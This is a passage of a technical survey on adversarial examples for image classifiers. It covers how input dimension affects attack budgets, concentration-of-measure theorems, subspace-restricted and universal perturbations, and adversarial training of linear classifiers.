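The budget also depends on the scale of the inputs. In the data that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used, pixel values between 0 and 1 had a standard deviation of about 0.2. Scaling unit-variance inputs down to that standard deviation reduces the ℓ∞ budget at d = 3,072 from 0.023 to 0.0045, little more than one brightness step in an 8-bit image. If every input is instead rescaled to an ℓ2 norm of 1, the ℓ2 budget falls as 1/√d rather than staying constant, and the ℓ∞ budget falls as 1.25/d. A claim that budgets fall with dimension therefore means little unless it specifies how the inputs are scaled.

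Enlarging an image adds dimensions without adding information. If each pixel becomes a b by b block of identical pixels, and a linear classifier divides each old weight equally among the b² copies, the score and ‖w‖1 stay the same, so the ℓ∞ budget does too. But ‖w‖2 shrinks by a factor of b, so the ℓ2 budget grows by the same factor.

But other classifiers give these images exactly the same scores. For b = 2, a weight of 1 can become four weights of 0.25, or it can become 1, −1, 1 and 0. Both sets add up to 1, so the two classifiers agree on every enlarged image. But the absolute values add up to 1 in the first set and 3 in the second, so an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change the four pixels separately, needs only a third of the budget against the second classifier. Clean enlarged images can't be used to distinguish the two classifiers, so whether the extra dimensions do harm depends on which one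 training produces.

### Enlarging and shrinking images in experiments

For a neural network, the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) with respect to the input plays approximately the role of w. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, at the start of training, the ℓ1 norm of this gradient grows as √d for almost any arrangement of fully connected and convolutional layers. Their proof assumes random weights with mean zero and variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit. Training breaks these assumptions, so they also ran experiments.

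In 2018, researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which raised the input dimension d from 3,072 to as much as 196,608. They trained similar convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size and attacked them with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.08% of the pixel range. After ordinary training, the gradient's ℓ1 norm still grew linearly with √d, and vulnerability grew with it. Accuracy on clean images didn't depend on image size.

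Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, weakened this effect and, when strong enough, removed it. Accuracy began to fall at about the strength where the effect had nearly disappeared. At every image size, adversarial training gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, as if the networks had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels. A further experiment used about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels and shrunken copies of them. Vulnerability again rose with size, but adversarially trained networks achieved a better trade-off on the full-size photographs, whose additional pixels carried real detail, than on the shrunken ones.

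Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 56 and 112 pixels per side. Networks trained in the ordinary way were much easier to fool on the larger digits. But the group proved that enlargement changes the best achievable robustness only by rescaling the ℓ2 norm. Suppose each side grows by a factor of b. If every classifier of the original digits has adversarial examples within ε for some share of a class, then every classifier of the enlarged digits has them within bε for the same share. The converse also holds. With adversarial training, each doubling of the side length doubled the ℓ2 budget an attack needed, as the theorem predicts. The ordinary networks' weakness on larger digits therefore came from their training.

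Shafahi and colleagues then compared two datasets of nearly equal dimension, the 56×56-pixel digits (3,136 dimensions) and CIFAR-10 (3,072 dimensions). The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute most of the difference to the complexity of the images.

The most recent test uses larger images and many more networks. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks to recognise vegetable seeds, recognise dishes of food, or tell which of ten image generators had made a picture. They measured the mean squared error (the average squared change per colour value) needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between 64 and 400 pixels, this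 error fell about sixfold for the most robust food classifiers and more than twentyfold for the most robust generator classifiers.

Mean squared error is ε²/d for an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε, so it can fall while ε rises if d grows fast enough, as happened here. The ℓ2 norm of the perturbation rose from about 2.0 to 5.2 on food and from about 0.9 to 1.2 on the generator task. A linear classifier with random weights would need the same ℓ2 budget at every size, while a network with the best achievable robustness on images enlarged by copying would need 6.25 times as much at 400 pixels as at 64. The measured norms grew by factors of about 2.6 and 1.3, which lie between these two cases.

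The generator comparison is the less controlled of the two, because the most robust network at 400 pixels had a different architecture and defence from the one at 64, and resized every image to 224 pixels before classifying it. All these figures come from a search that may miss smaller perturbations.

### Why errors are close in high dimensions

Some high-dimensional distributions have most of their probability close to every region that isn't too improbable. This property, called concentration of measure, leads to claims about every possible classifier.

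A point with d = 3,072 independent standard normal entries is about 55 from the centre, and two such points are typically about 78 apart. Along any single direction, however, a point is rarely more than 2 or 3 from the centre. If a classifier is wrong whenever the first entry exceeds 2.33, it is wrong on 1% of points. Adding 2.33 to the first entry makes it wrong on half of all points, and adding 4.65 makes it wrong on 99%. The sizes of these changes don't depend on d, while the typical distance between two points grows as √d.

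No error region of the same probability keeps the errors farther away than a half-space, which is everything on one side of a hyperplane. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a region has probability Φ(a), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal number is below a, then the set of points within distance η of the region has probability at least Φ(a + η). A half-space attains this minimum exactly.

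Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested a similar result on two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to say which sphere a point comes from. Their theorem assumes that points are uniformly distributed on the inner sphere and that the classifier gets a share p of them right, with p at least 0.5 but below 1. The average distance to the nearest error is then at most a constant times

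$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt d}$$

Gilmer's group trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors among 20 million test points. A search confined to the inner sphere, where the correct answer is always the same, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. For an error rate of one in ten million, the curve the group derives from the theorem gives a maximum average distance of about 0.23.

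The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier exists for this task. A simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned a perfect boundary from unlimited training data. When trained on a million points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but it still had adversarial examples. In this setting, a classifier's errors can be much farther from the data only if they are much rarer.

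Shafahi and colleagues dropped the requirement that the classifier make errors. They proved one theorem for the sphere and another for the unit cube, where every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Both assume that the density of a class has an upper limit and that the classifier assigns the class to at most half of the space. On the cube with an ℓ2 budget, a random image from the class is either misclassified already or within ε of an image with a different predicted class, with probability at least

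$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Here U is the highest density of the class, and the exponent includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and a perturbation of size 1 is enough for more than 99% of images in any dimension. For comparison, the diagonal of the cube has length √d.

The bound for ℓ∞ on the cube is no better than the one for ℓ2, even though an ℓ∞ budget of 1 is enough to replace the whole image. This is because a classifier can depend on a single pixel. If it only tests whether that pixel is above 0.5, the distance to its boundary depends on that pixel alone, so more dimensions don't help an ℓ∞ attacker.

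Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a function turns a list of independent standard normal numbers, the latent variables, into images, and that an image never changes by more than L times the change in its latent variables. If no predicted class covers more than half of the images, then for more than 80% of images, a perturbation of size 2L can change the predicted class. With many latent variables and a small L, 2L is a small fraction of the image's norm.

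The theorems for the cube and for smooth generators count any change in the predicted class as an attack. If the classifier is perfect, every such attack is inconsistent, because the true class changes too. The concentric-spheres theorem avoids this problem because it concerns actual errors.

### Why real images may escape the theorems

The cube theorem depends heavily on U, the maximum density of a class. If a class occupies a cube with sides half as long, U is at least 2^3072 at d = 3,072, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, nearly half the diagonal of the full cube. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so image classes occupy a very small part of the cube. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore doubt that the data are the cause and look for it in the classifiers. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) adds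 that natural images may be a tiny fraction of the region of inputs a network assigns to their class. If they all lie in the middle of that region, a theorem about its typical points doesn't apply to them.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) formalized this objection by proving that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with d. This condition doesn't guarantee robustness, because the classes also have to be far enough apart.

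Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked the volume condition by drawing a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which the images vary. For the vegetable seeds, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths fell from 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 by 96. With volumes this small, the cube theorem yields a result at 96 by 96 pixels only for mean squared errors above about 0.9, on a scale where turning a black image white gives an error of 1. The attacks on their networks typically succeeded with errors between 0.000001 and 0.0001.

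The volume estimate is rough. Each seed class had only 300 original photographs, which flips, crops and other alterations expanded to about 30,000, barely more than the 27,648 dimensions of the larger images. That is enough to compute a volume, but the true class may vary in directions these copies miss. Even so, the box's volume would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the bound to be useful.

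The same group proved a new concentration result for targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong class. If ten predicted classes each fill a tenth of the cube, reaching a chosen class requires at most about 0.86 of additional ℓ2 norm in any dimension. The theorem again needs a class density that doesn't grow too quickly, so it has the same limitation with real images. In their experiments, however, the additional mean squared error that a targeted attack needed shrank as image size increased. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies this kind of geometry to convolutional networks with random weights.

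When researchers have worked out what a concentration bound would allow on real data, they have found networks to be much more fragile than the bound requires. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region for MNIST, a half-space along the direction in which the digits vary most. It contains 1% of the digits, and the average ℓ2 distance from a digit to the region is 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, so the error rate alone doesn't force errors to be that close.

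Fawzi and colleagues found a larger gap on CIFAR-10, using a generator with 100 latent variables as a model of the images. By their bound, a quarter of the images must have an adversarial perturbation no larger than 10% of the average image norm. In practice, about 0.02% was enough for ordinary networks and about 0.2% for an adversarially trained network. The bound doesn't rule out classifiers far more robust than these, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, likewise concludes that concentration of measure probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

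## Attacks confined to a subspace of the input

Many attackers control only part of the input. Godfrey and colleagues give the example of a system with 500 input dimensions in which the attacker can change only 50. This attacker's perturbations form a subspace V of dimension k = 50, because adding two of them or rescaling one gives another. A subspace can also consist of all changes that leave an image's total brightness the same, all changes that leave the true score t·x the same, or all changes that hidden variables can produce. The dual norm of w overstates what an attacker confined to a subspace can do, so a distance replaces it.

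### The largest score change within a subspace

Let V⊥ be the set of vectors u that are orthogonal to V, so that u·δ = 0 for every δ in V. The most that the attacker can change the score is the budget times the ℓp* distance from w to V⊥:

$$\max_{\delta\in V,\ \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\min_{u\in V^\perp}\|w-u\|_{p^*}$$

One half of the proof follows from Hölder's inequality. For any u in V⊥ and any δ in V, w·δ = (w − u)·δ, which is at most ‖w − u‖p*‖δ‖p. This bound holds in particular for the u nearest to w, so the attacker can't exceed the right-hand side.

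It remains to show that the attacker can reach this bound. Let M be the largest value of w·δ over all δ in V with ‖δ‖p ≤ 1. If M = 0, then w is orthogonal to V and both sides are zero. Otherwise, the points δ in V with w·δ = M form a flat set. Every point in it has norm at least 1, because scaling up a shorter one would give a value above M, so the set misses the open unit ball. Since the ball is convex, some hyperplane contains the whole flat set and also misses the ball (this is a form of the Hahn–Banach theorem). This hyperplane has the form w′·δ = M for some w′, and ‖w′‖p* is at most M because the hyperplane misses the ball. The hyperplane also contains the flat set, so w′ and w give the same score change for every δ in V, which means that u = w − w′ lies in V⊥. The distance from w to V⊥ is therefore at most M, which completes the proof.

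The margin changes accordingly:

$$\text{margin}_{p,V}(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\min_{u\in V^\perp}\|w-u\|_{p^*}}$$

If w is orthogonal to V, the denominator is zero and no budget is enough, however close x is to the boundary.

In the earlier example, w = (3, −4, 12) and the score is 6.5. If the attacker can only make changes whose coordinates sum to zero, V⊥ consists of the vectors (c, c, c). The distance from w to V⊥ is then the smallest dual norm that can be left after subtracting a constant c from all three weights. The best c is the median of the weights for an ℓ∞ attacker, their mean for an ℓ2 attacker and the midpoint of their range for an ℓ1 attacker.

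| Attack norm | Best constant c | Distance from w to V⊥ | Smallest budget within V | Smallest budget without the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 | 0 + 7 + 9 = 16 | 0.406 | 0.342 |
| ℓ2 | 11/3 | 11.34 | 0.573 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 8 | 0.813 | 0.542 |

A classifier with weights (5, 5, 5) reacts only to the sum of the inputs, so this attacker can't change its score at all.

For an ℓ2 attacker, the distance is ‖ΠVw‖2, the length of w's projection onto V. If V consists of changes to k given coordinates, u can cancel all the other weights, and the distance is the ℓp* norm of the k weights that remain. Godfrey and colleagues prove the margin formula for subspaces that are an exact copy of k-dimensional space with its ℓp norm. Coordinate subspaces meet this condition for every p, and all subspaces meet it for p = 2. The zero-sum plane doesn't meet it for p = ∞, because its intersection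 with the ℓ∞ ball is a hexagon, while the two-dimensional ℓ∞ ball is a square.

### A scaling law for random coordinates

Suppose the attacker gets k coordinates at random. Each weight has a chance of k/d of being among them, so on average over many draws

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\in\text{draw}}|w_i|^{p^*}\Big]=\frac{k}{d}\,\|w\|_{p^*}^{p^*}$$

Taking the p*-th root suggests that the attacker can typically change the score by

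$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac{k}{d}\Big)^{1/p^*}\|w\|_{p^*}$$

For a given classifier and dataset, the success rate then depends on ε and k only through the product ε(k/d)^(1/p*). For the same success rate, an attacker who can change only 10% of the coordinates needs 10 times the budget in ℓ∞, where p* = 1, and √10 or about 3.2 times the budget in ℓ2. With 1% of the coordinates, the factors are 100 and 10.

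Godfrey and colleagues write the step with the root as an equality, but it is approximate. The calculation gives the root of an average, while the law uses the average of the roots, which is smaller unless p* = 1 or the norm is the same for every draw. The difference is negligible when there are many weights of similar size. For 3,072 normally distributed weights and a 10% draw, the difference is less than 0.1% in ℓ2, and the norm typically varies by about 4% from draw to draw.

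The law fails when only one weight is nonzero. A 10% draw misses that weight nine times out of ten, and then no attack succeeds at any budget. The average ℓ2 norm of the drawn weights is 0.1 times the nonzero weight's magnitude, not the 0.316 times that the law gives. For ℓ∞ attacks the law gives the exact average, but no single draw matches it, because each draw includes either all of the weight or none of it.

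The exponent also depends on the kind of random subspace. In ℓ2, a uniformly random subspace obeys the same law as random coordinates, but in ℓ∞ it doesn't. For normally distributed weights, with d = 150,528 and k equal to 1% of d, the law for coordinates gives a factor of 100. The projection of w onto a uniformly random V has a tenth of w's ℓ2 length, and its largest entry is only about five times the typical one. Using this projection as the perturbation reduces the factor to about 40. No perturbation in V can reduce it below about 8, because an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows an ℓ2 norm of at most ε√d. Up to a logarithmic factor, the required budget therefore grows as √(d/k) rather than d/k.

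### Tests on image networks

Godfrey and colleagues tested the law on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet. (ResNets are a common family of image networks, numbered by their layers.) For each image, they drew a new set of k coordinates and ran 16 steps of projected gradient descent on those coordinates. They tried 32 values each of k and ε on the two smaller datasets, and eight of each on ImageNet, where they used 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images. Standard step sizes often left the perturbation much smaller than ε allowed, which would have distorted the comparison, so they adjusted the step size to the norm, ε and, for ℓ∞, k.

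The success rates form a separate curve for each k when plotted against ε alone, but the curves almost coincide on all three datasets when plotted against εk/d for ℓ∞ or ε√(k/d) for ℓ2. On MNIST, uniformly random subspaces gave similar results in ℓ2, the only norm for which they were tested.

The group reports that success drops substantially only when the attacker can use less than about 10% of the dimensions. That figure depends on the budget, since the law has no threshold at 10%. If the budget is far larger than the unrestricted attack needs, cutting its effective size to a tenth still leaves enough to fool most images. With a smaller budget, the drop would start at a higher share of dimensions.

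The law fails when k/d is small enough, because no pixel can change by more than 1. If an ℓ∞ attack on all pixels needs a budget of 8/255, the budget given by the law exceeds 1 once k/d is below about 3%.

The averaging argument doesn't cover ℓ1, because the attacker's power then depends on the single largest weight in the draw. Applying the law anyway would give an exponent 1/p* of zero, so k would make no difference. Godfrey and colleagues instead estimated how much smaller the largest of k normally distributed weights is than the largest of d. On MNIST, with d = 784, this estimate implies that an attacker with 10% of the coordinates needs about 1.3 times the usual budget, and one with 1% needs about 2.1 times. The estimate improved the match between curves for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones. An inexact search for perturbations may explain part of the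 mismatch, since success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell at the largest ℓ1 budgets, which can't happen with an exact attack.

*Robustness of classifiers* had already proved the ℓ2 version of the law. For a linear classifier and a uniformly random V, the smallest ℓ2 attack within V is about √(d/k) times as large as the smallest attack overall, because the squared length of w's projection onto V is on average k/d times that of w. When k is at least 250, the ratio of the two attack sizes is between about 0.9 and 1.14 times √(d/k) with high probability.

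The same paper extends the result to curved boundaries. It measures curvature by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary, touching it at a given point. When k is smaller, the perturbation has to be larger and the boundary has to be flatter for the result to hold. At k = d/100, the ball's radius must be at least about 500 times the distance from the input to the boundary. The boundaries of real networks seem flat enough. On four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images each, the measured ratio averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times √(d/k) for every k down to d/100.

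Godfrey and colleagues contributed the dependence on p and the link to success rates. They take the match as support for Goodfellow and colleagues' view that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. They also derive a prediction from Shafahi and colleagues' concentration theorems, in which k has no effect for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They don't call this a contradiction, because those theorems rest on a series of inequalities and were not meant to give the exact form of the curve. The more recent experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied d and let the attacker change every pixel, so they don't test the exponent in k/d.

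### Subspaces that overlap the gradients

An attacker who can choose V does much better than the scaling law predicts. Against a linear classifier, the one-dimensional subspace spanned by w (k = 1) is enough for the full ℓ2 attack. In a neural network, the gradient that plays the role of w varies between inputs, so a good V has to overlap with most of the gradients.

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, turned this into a condition. Let f be the score of a two-class network and η(x) its gradient at x, scaled to length 1. V is adversarially viable, with overlap α and failure rate ρ, if

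$$\Pr\big(\|\Pi_V\,\eta(X)\|_2\ge\alpha\big)\ge 1-\rho$$

where X is a random input from the positive class. An overlap of 1 means that the gradient lies inside V, and an overlap of 0 means that it is orthogonal to V.

The success of attacks that use only a network's outputs prompted this work. One such attack, SimBA, changes as few as 1,665 random coordinates of an ImageNet image, about 1% of the total, and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time. A random k-dimensional subspace V has an overlap of about √(k/d), which is small but sometimes large enough for an attack to succeed. Dohmatob and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier, standard normal inputs and k = √d. An attack with an ℓ2 budget of d^(1/4) can then move about 68% of positive inputs to the negative class. For d = 150,528, the attack uses 388 random dimensions and a budget of 19.7, about 5% of a typical input's norm.

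For nonlinear networks, they prove a lower bound on the fooling rate, the share of positive inputs that a perturbation in V can move to the negative class. They assume that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance and that its length is at least β for all but a share γ of the inputs. For any ℓ2 budget up to αβ/L, the fooling rate is on average at least

$$\Pr\Big(\frac{f(X)}{\|\nabla f(X)\|_2}\le\frac{\alpha\varepsilon}{2}\Big)-\rho-\gamma$$

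The fraction inside the brackets is the margin that a linear approximation would give. The bound comes from moving the input a distance ε against the part of the gradient that lies in V. If the gradient were constant, the score would fall by at least αε‖∇f‖2. Changes in the gradient can reduce this fall by at most Lε²/2, and the limit on ε ensures that this is no more than half the fall. The attack therefore works whenever f(x) is at most αε‖∇f‖2/2.

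The result needs the limit on ε because, if the negative region is a ball, an attacker confined to a proper subspace may miss it however large the perturbation is. Subtracting ρ and γ can also make the bound negative, and a negative bound guarantees nothing.

Choosing V well means collecting gradient directions from many inputs and keeping the k directions in which they vary the most, which are the top eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. Let s be the sum of the k largest eigenvalues. The squared overlap then averages at least s. Since it can't exceed 1, it can't be small very often, and Markov's inequality gives a failure rate of at most

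$$\rho\le\frac{1-s}{1-\alpha^2}$$

for any α below √s. If ten directions account for s = 0.9, the overlap is at least 0.7 for at least 80% of inputs, whatever the value of d. Ten random dimensions out of 150,528 have an overlap of about 0.008. To first order, the random subspace therefore needs at least 86 times the ℓ2 budget on those inputs.

An earlier version of the paper, *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), reports tests of both kinds of subspace on two-layer networks with simulated data and on a convolutional network that told handwritten 0s from 8s. From 1,000 gradients per network, Dohmatob and colleagues found one eigenvalue much larger than the rest, and the fooling rate along the corresponding direction rose quickly with the budget. The measured rates stayed above the lower bounds in every test. The same version also gives an upper bound for convex scores.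 If the overlap is at most α at every positive input, the fooling rate can't exceed the share of inputs whose linear margin is at most αε, so a subspace nearly orthogonal to all the gradients is nearly useless to the attacker.

Recent attacks use the same idea to save effort. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that, to first order, the smallest ℓ2 attack is a multiple of the difference between two class gradients. With C classes, the attack for each input therefore lies in a space of at most C dimensions. But the class gradients differ between images and change at every step of a longer attack, so the argument doesn't prove that one small subspace works for all images.

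Liu and colleagues looked for a space that many images share by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, on gradients from a reference network. They then limited the random directions of several output-only attacks to those the autoencoder can produce. This made the attacks more effective and more efficient, even against networks whose architecture and training data differed from the reference network's. *CIVA* (2026) builds a space more directly, for attacks on agents that act on video frames. It collects gradient-guided perturbations, each with 12,288 pixel values, from one recorded run of the agent and keeps their leading directions.

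### One perturbation for many inputs

A universal perturbation is a single vector that changes the predicted class of many inputs. For a linear classifier, the ℓ2 perturbation −εw/‖w‖2 changes the class of every positive input whose margin is below ε, because the best direction doesn't depend on x. It doesn't change the class of inputs that are already negative. An attacker confined to a line (k = 1) has slightly more freedom, because they can choose the sign and size of the perturbation for each input.

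Neural networks have no single weight vector, so it was less expected when Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single, barely visible perturbations that made the best networks of the time misclassify most natural images. The perturbations also worked on networks other than the one they came from. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the decision boundaries around different images must be geometrically correlated. In Dohmatob and colleagues' terms, some direction must overlap with a large share of the gradients.

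Their algorithm builds on DeepFool. It goes through a set of training images, pushes each one across its boundary, adds that push to a running total and, if necessary, shrinks the total back into the permitted ball. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), 2,000 training images are enough to make a perturbation that fools ImageNet networks on about half of all images, and the method works with both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) gives fooling rates of up to 93%. A perturbation made for VGG-16 still fooled each of five other networks on at least 56% of images.

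Dohmatob and colleagues also found a case in which a random direction is universal. Suppose the positive class fills a ball of radius 1 evenly. Moving every point by ε in any one direction pushes at least a fraction 1 − e^(−dε²/8) of them out of the ball. For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, that is about 98%. In high dimensions almost all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface, so a short step in nearly any direction leads outside. They prove a similar result for any bounded region, but there only some directions work. Both results require the points to fill the region evenly, which isn't true of photographs.

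### How many orthogonal directions succeed

Universal perturbations show that one direction can work for many inputs. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many different directions work for a single input. They counted directions at right angles to each other, so that none is a variation on another.

For a linear classifier, the maximum number n of orthogonal directions in which a perturbation of length ε succeeds is (ε/m)², rounded down and capped at d, where m is the ℓ2 margin of x. A perturbation of length ε along a unit vector r succeeds if the inner product of r with the best direction is at least m/ε. The squared inner products of the best direction with a set of orthogonal unit vectors add up to at most 1, so at most (ε/m)² of those vectors can succeed. The attacker can reach the maximum by choosing n orthogonal unit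 vectors that each have an inner product of 1/√n with the best direction. There are up to four successful directions when ε is twice the margin, and up to a hundred when it is ten times the margin.

This agrees with the √(d/k) rule for random subspaces. If we divide the input space at random into d/k orthogonal subspaces of dimension k, each contains an attack about √(d/k) times as long as the shortest attack in the full space. A budget of that size therefore allows about d/k orthogonal attacks, which is the maximum for that budget.

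Tramèr and colleagues applied the formula to MNIST networks, using the gradient of the loss in place of w and an ℓ2 budget of 5, and checked which perturbations fooled the network. On a fully connected network, they found an average of 44.28 successful directions per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. A linear classifier would need a budget about 6.7 times the margin to have 44 such directions. On average, 24.87 of the directions also fooled a second, deeper network. Random combinations of these perturbations, also with norm 5, fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%.

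Convolutional networks had fewer such directions, with an average of 15.18 on the network under attack, of which only 2.24 carried over to another network. Random combinations still fooled the attacked network in 80% of cases and the other in 63%. All these counts are for ℓ2, and the group left finding the largest possible number of orthogonal attacks in other norms, such as ℓ∞, as an open problem.

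## Training a linear classifier against a norm ball

Adversarial training fits a classifier to attacked inputs instead of clean ones. For a neural network, this requires searching for a new attack on each training example as the weights change. A linear classifier needs no search, because the largest reduction in margin that an attack can cause is the radius of the norm ball times the dual norm of the weights.

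### The worst-case loss

The label y is +1 or −1, so y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right. Training minimizes the sum of a loss g(y(w·x)) over the training examples. The usual classification losses, such as the logistic loss g(z) = log(1 + e^−z), are non-increasing, so a larger y(w·x) never gives a larger loss.

The attacker therefore does the most damage by making y(w·(x + δ)) as small as possible. Within the ball, the perturbation can lower it by at most ε‖w‖p*, so

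$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} g\big(y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)=g\big(y(w\cdot x)-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}\big)$$

Since the best perturbation doesn't depend on x, adversarial training shifts the two classes towards each other by a fixed amount and searches for weights that still separate them. If pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, the drop in margin also depends on x, so we can no longer subtract the same term from every example's margin.

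When g is convex, the right-hand side is convex in w, so any local minimum is a global one. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) used this convexity to build solvers in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*. The dual norm has sharp corners that slow gradient descent, so for classification they replaced ε‖w‖p* with a separate variable constrained to be at least as large. After k steps, the gap between the solver's loss and the minimum is at most proportional to 1/k, or 1/k² with momentum. The corresponding guarantee for gradient descent on attacked examples is only 1/√k.

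Squared error, the usual loss in regression, rises on both sides of the correct value, so the attacker pushes the prediction further in the direction it is already wrong. The worst-case loss is (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖p*)².

### How this differs from a separate penalty

Statisticians often keep weights small by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\sum_i g\big(y_i(w\cdot x_i)\big)+\lambda\|w\|_{p^*}$$

Adversarial training puts the same norm inside g, where its effect depends on the example. Suppose ε‖w‖p* is 0.5 and g is the logistic loss. For a correctly classified example with y(w·x) = 4, the attack raises the loss from 0.018 to 0.030. For a misclassified example with y(w·x) = −1, it raises the loss from 1.31 to 1.70, an increase more than thirty times as large. The separate penalty adds λ‖w‖p* regardless of how well the classifier fits the examples.

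Adversarial training differs most from adding a separate norm penalty when the classifier can separate the training data with an ℓp margin above ε. For weights w that do so, y(w·x) − ε‖w‖p* is positive for every example, and doubling w doubles it. The total logistic loss therefore falls towards zero as the weights grow, so the adversarial loss doesn't keep them small as a separate penalty would.

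In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary error depends on the training budget even when the ℓ2 penalty is tuned to minimize that error at each budget. For small budgets, they could approximate adversarial training by ordinary training with two penalties, one proportional to the norm and one to its square. The strengths of these penalties depend on the data, particularly on the examples that the attack pushes across the boundary.

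Adversarial training resembles familiar penalties more closely in regression than in classification. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) connected it to methods that shrink the weights. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, training against ℓ2 attacks behaves like ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights, while training against ℓ∞ attacks behaves like the lasso, which penalizes the weights' ℓ1 norm and sets many of them to zero. When they predicted traits of 504 lines of wheat from whole-genome data, training against ℓ∞ attacks with a default budget gave an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.35, and the lasso, with a penalty tuned on held-out data, gave 0.38. This experiment tested ordinary prediction, so it supports the likeness to the lasso but doesn't measure robustness.

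### Weights that suit one attack and not another

The weight vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) both have an ℓ2 norm of 1. Their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 2, and their largest entries are 1 and ½. If both classifiers give an input the same score, an ℓ2 attacker needs the same budget to fool either one. An ℓ∞ attacker needs twice the budget for the first as for the second, and an ℓ1 attacker needs half.

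The choice between them can come from the training data and the attack. Take a training set with one positive example, x = (1, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and its mirror image −x as the negative example. For each norm, there is one direction of w with the largest margin, and it is the only one that withstands the largest budget any linear classifier can withstand:

| Weights chosen for the largest margin in | Weights | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ1 margin |
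|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | (3, 1, 1, 1) | 0.67 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| ℓ1 | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Going from the best ℓ1 defence to the best ℓ∞ defence doubles the ℓ∞ margin and halves the ℓ1 margin.

The closed form also covers an attacker who may choose either norm, with ε‖w‖p* replaced by the support function of the union of the two balls, max(ε1‖w‖∞, ε∞‖w‖1). With budgets of 1.2 for ℓ1 and 0.6 for ℓ∞, the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) fail against the ℓ1 attack and (½, ½, ½, ½) fail against the ℓ∞ attack, but (3, 1, 1, 1) withstands both. If the ℓ∞ budget rises to 0.8, no linear classifier withstands both attacks on these two examples, because any that withstands the ℓ∞ attack has an ℓ1 margin of at most 1.14, which is below the ℓ1 budget of 1.2. Tramèr and Boneh show that, on artificial data, nonlinear classifiers can't withstand attacks in both norms either.

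### Matching the penalty to the attack

Low loss on attacked training examples doesn't guarantee low robust error on new inputs. Yin and colleagues (2019) and *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* bounded the difference using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels. If training keeps ‖w‖r at or below some limit W, and there are n examples, the attack adds at most

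$$\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt n}\,\max\big(d^{\,1/p^*-1/r},\,1\big)$$

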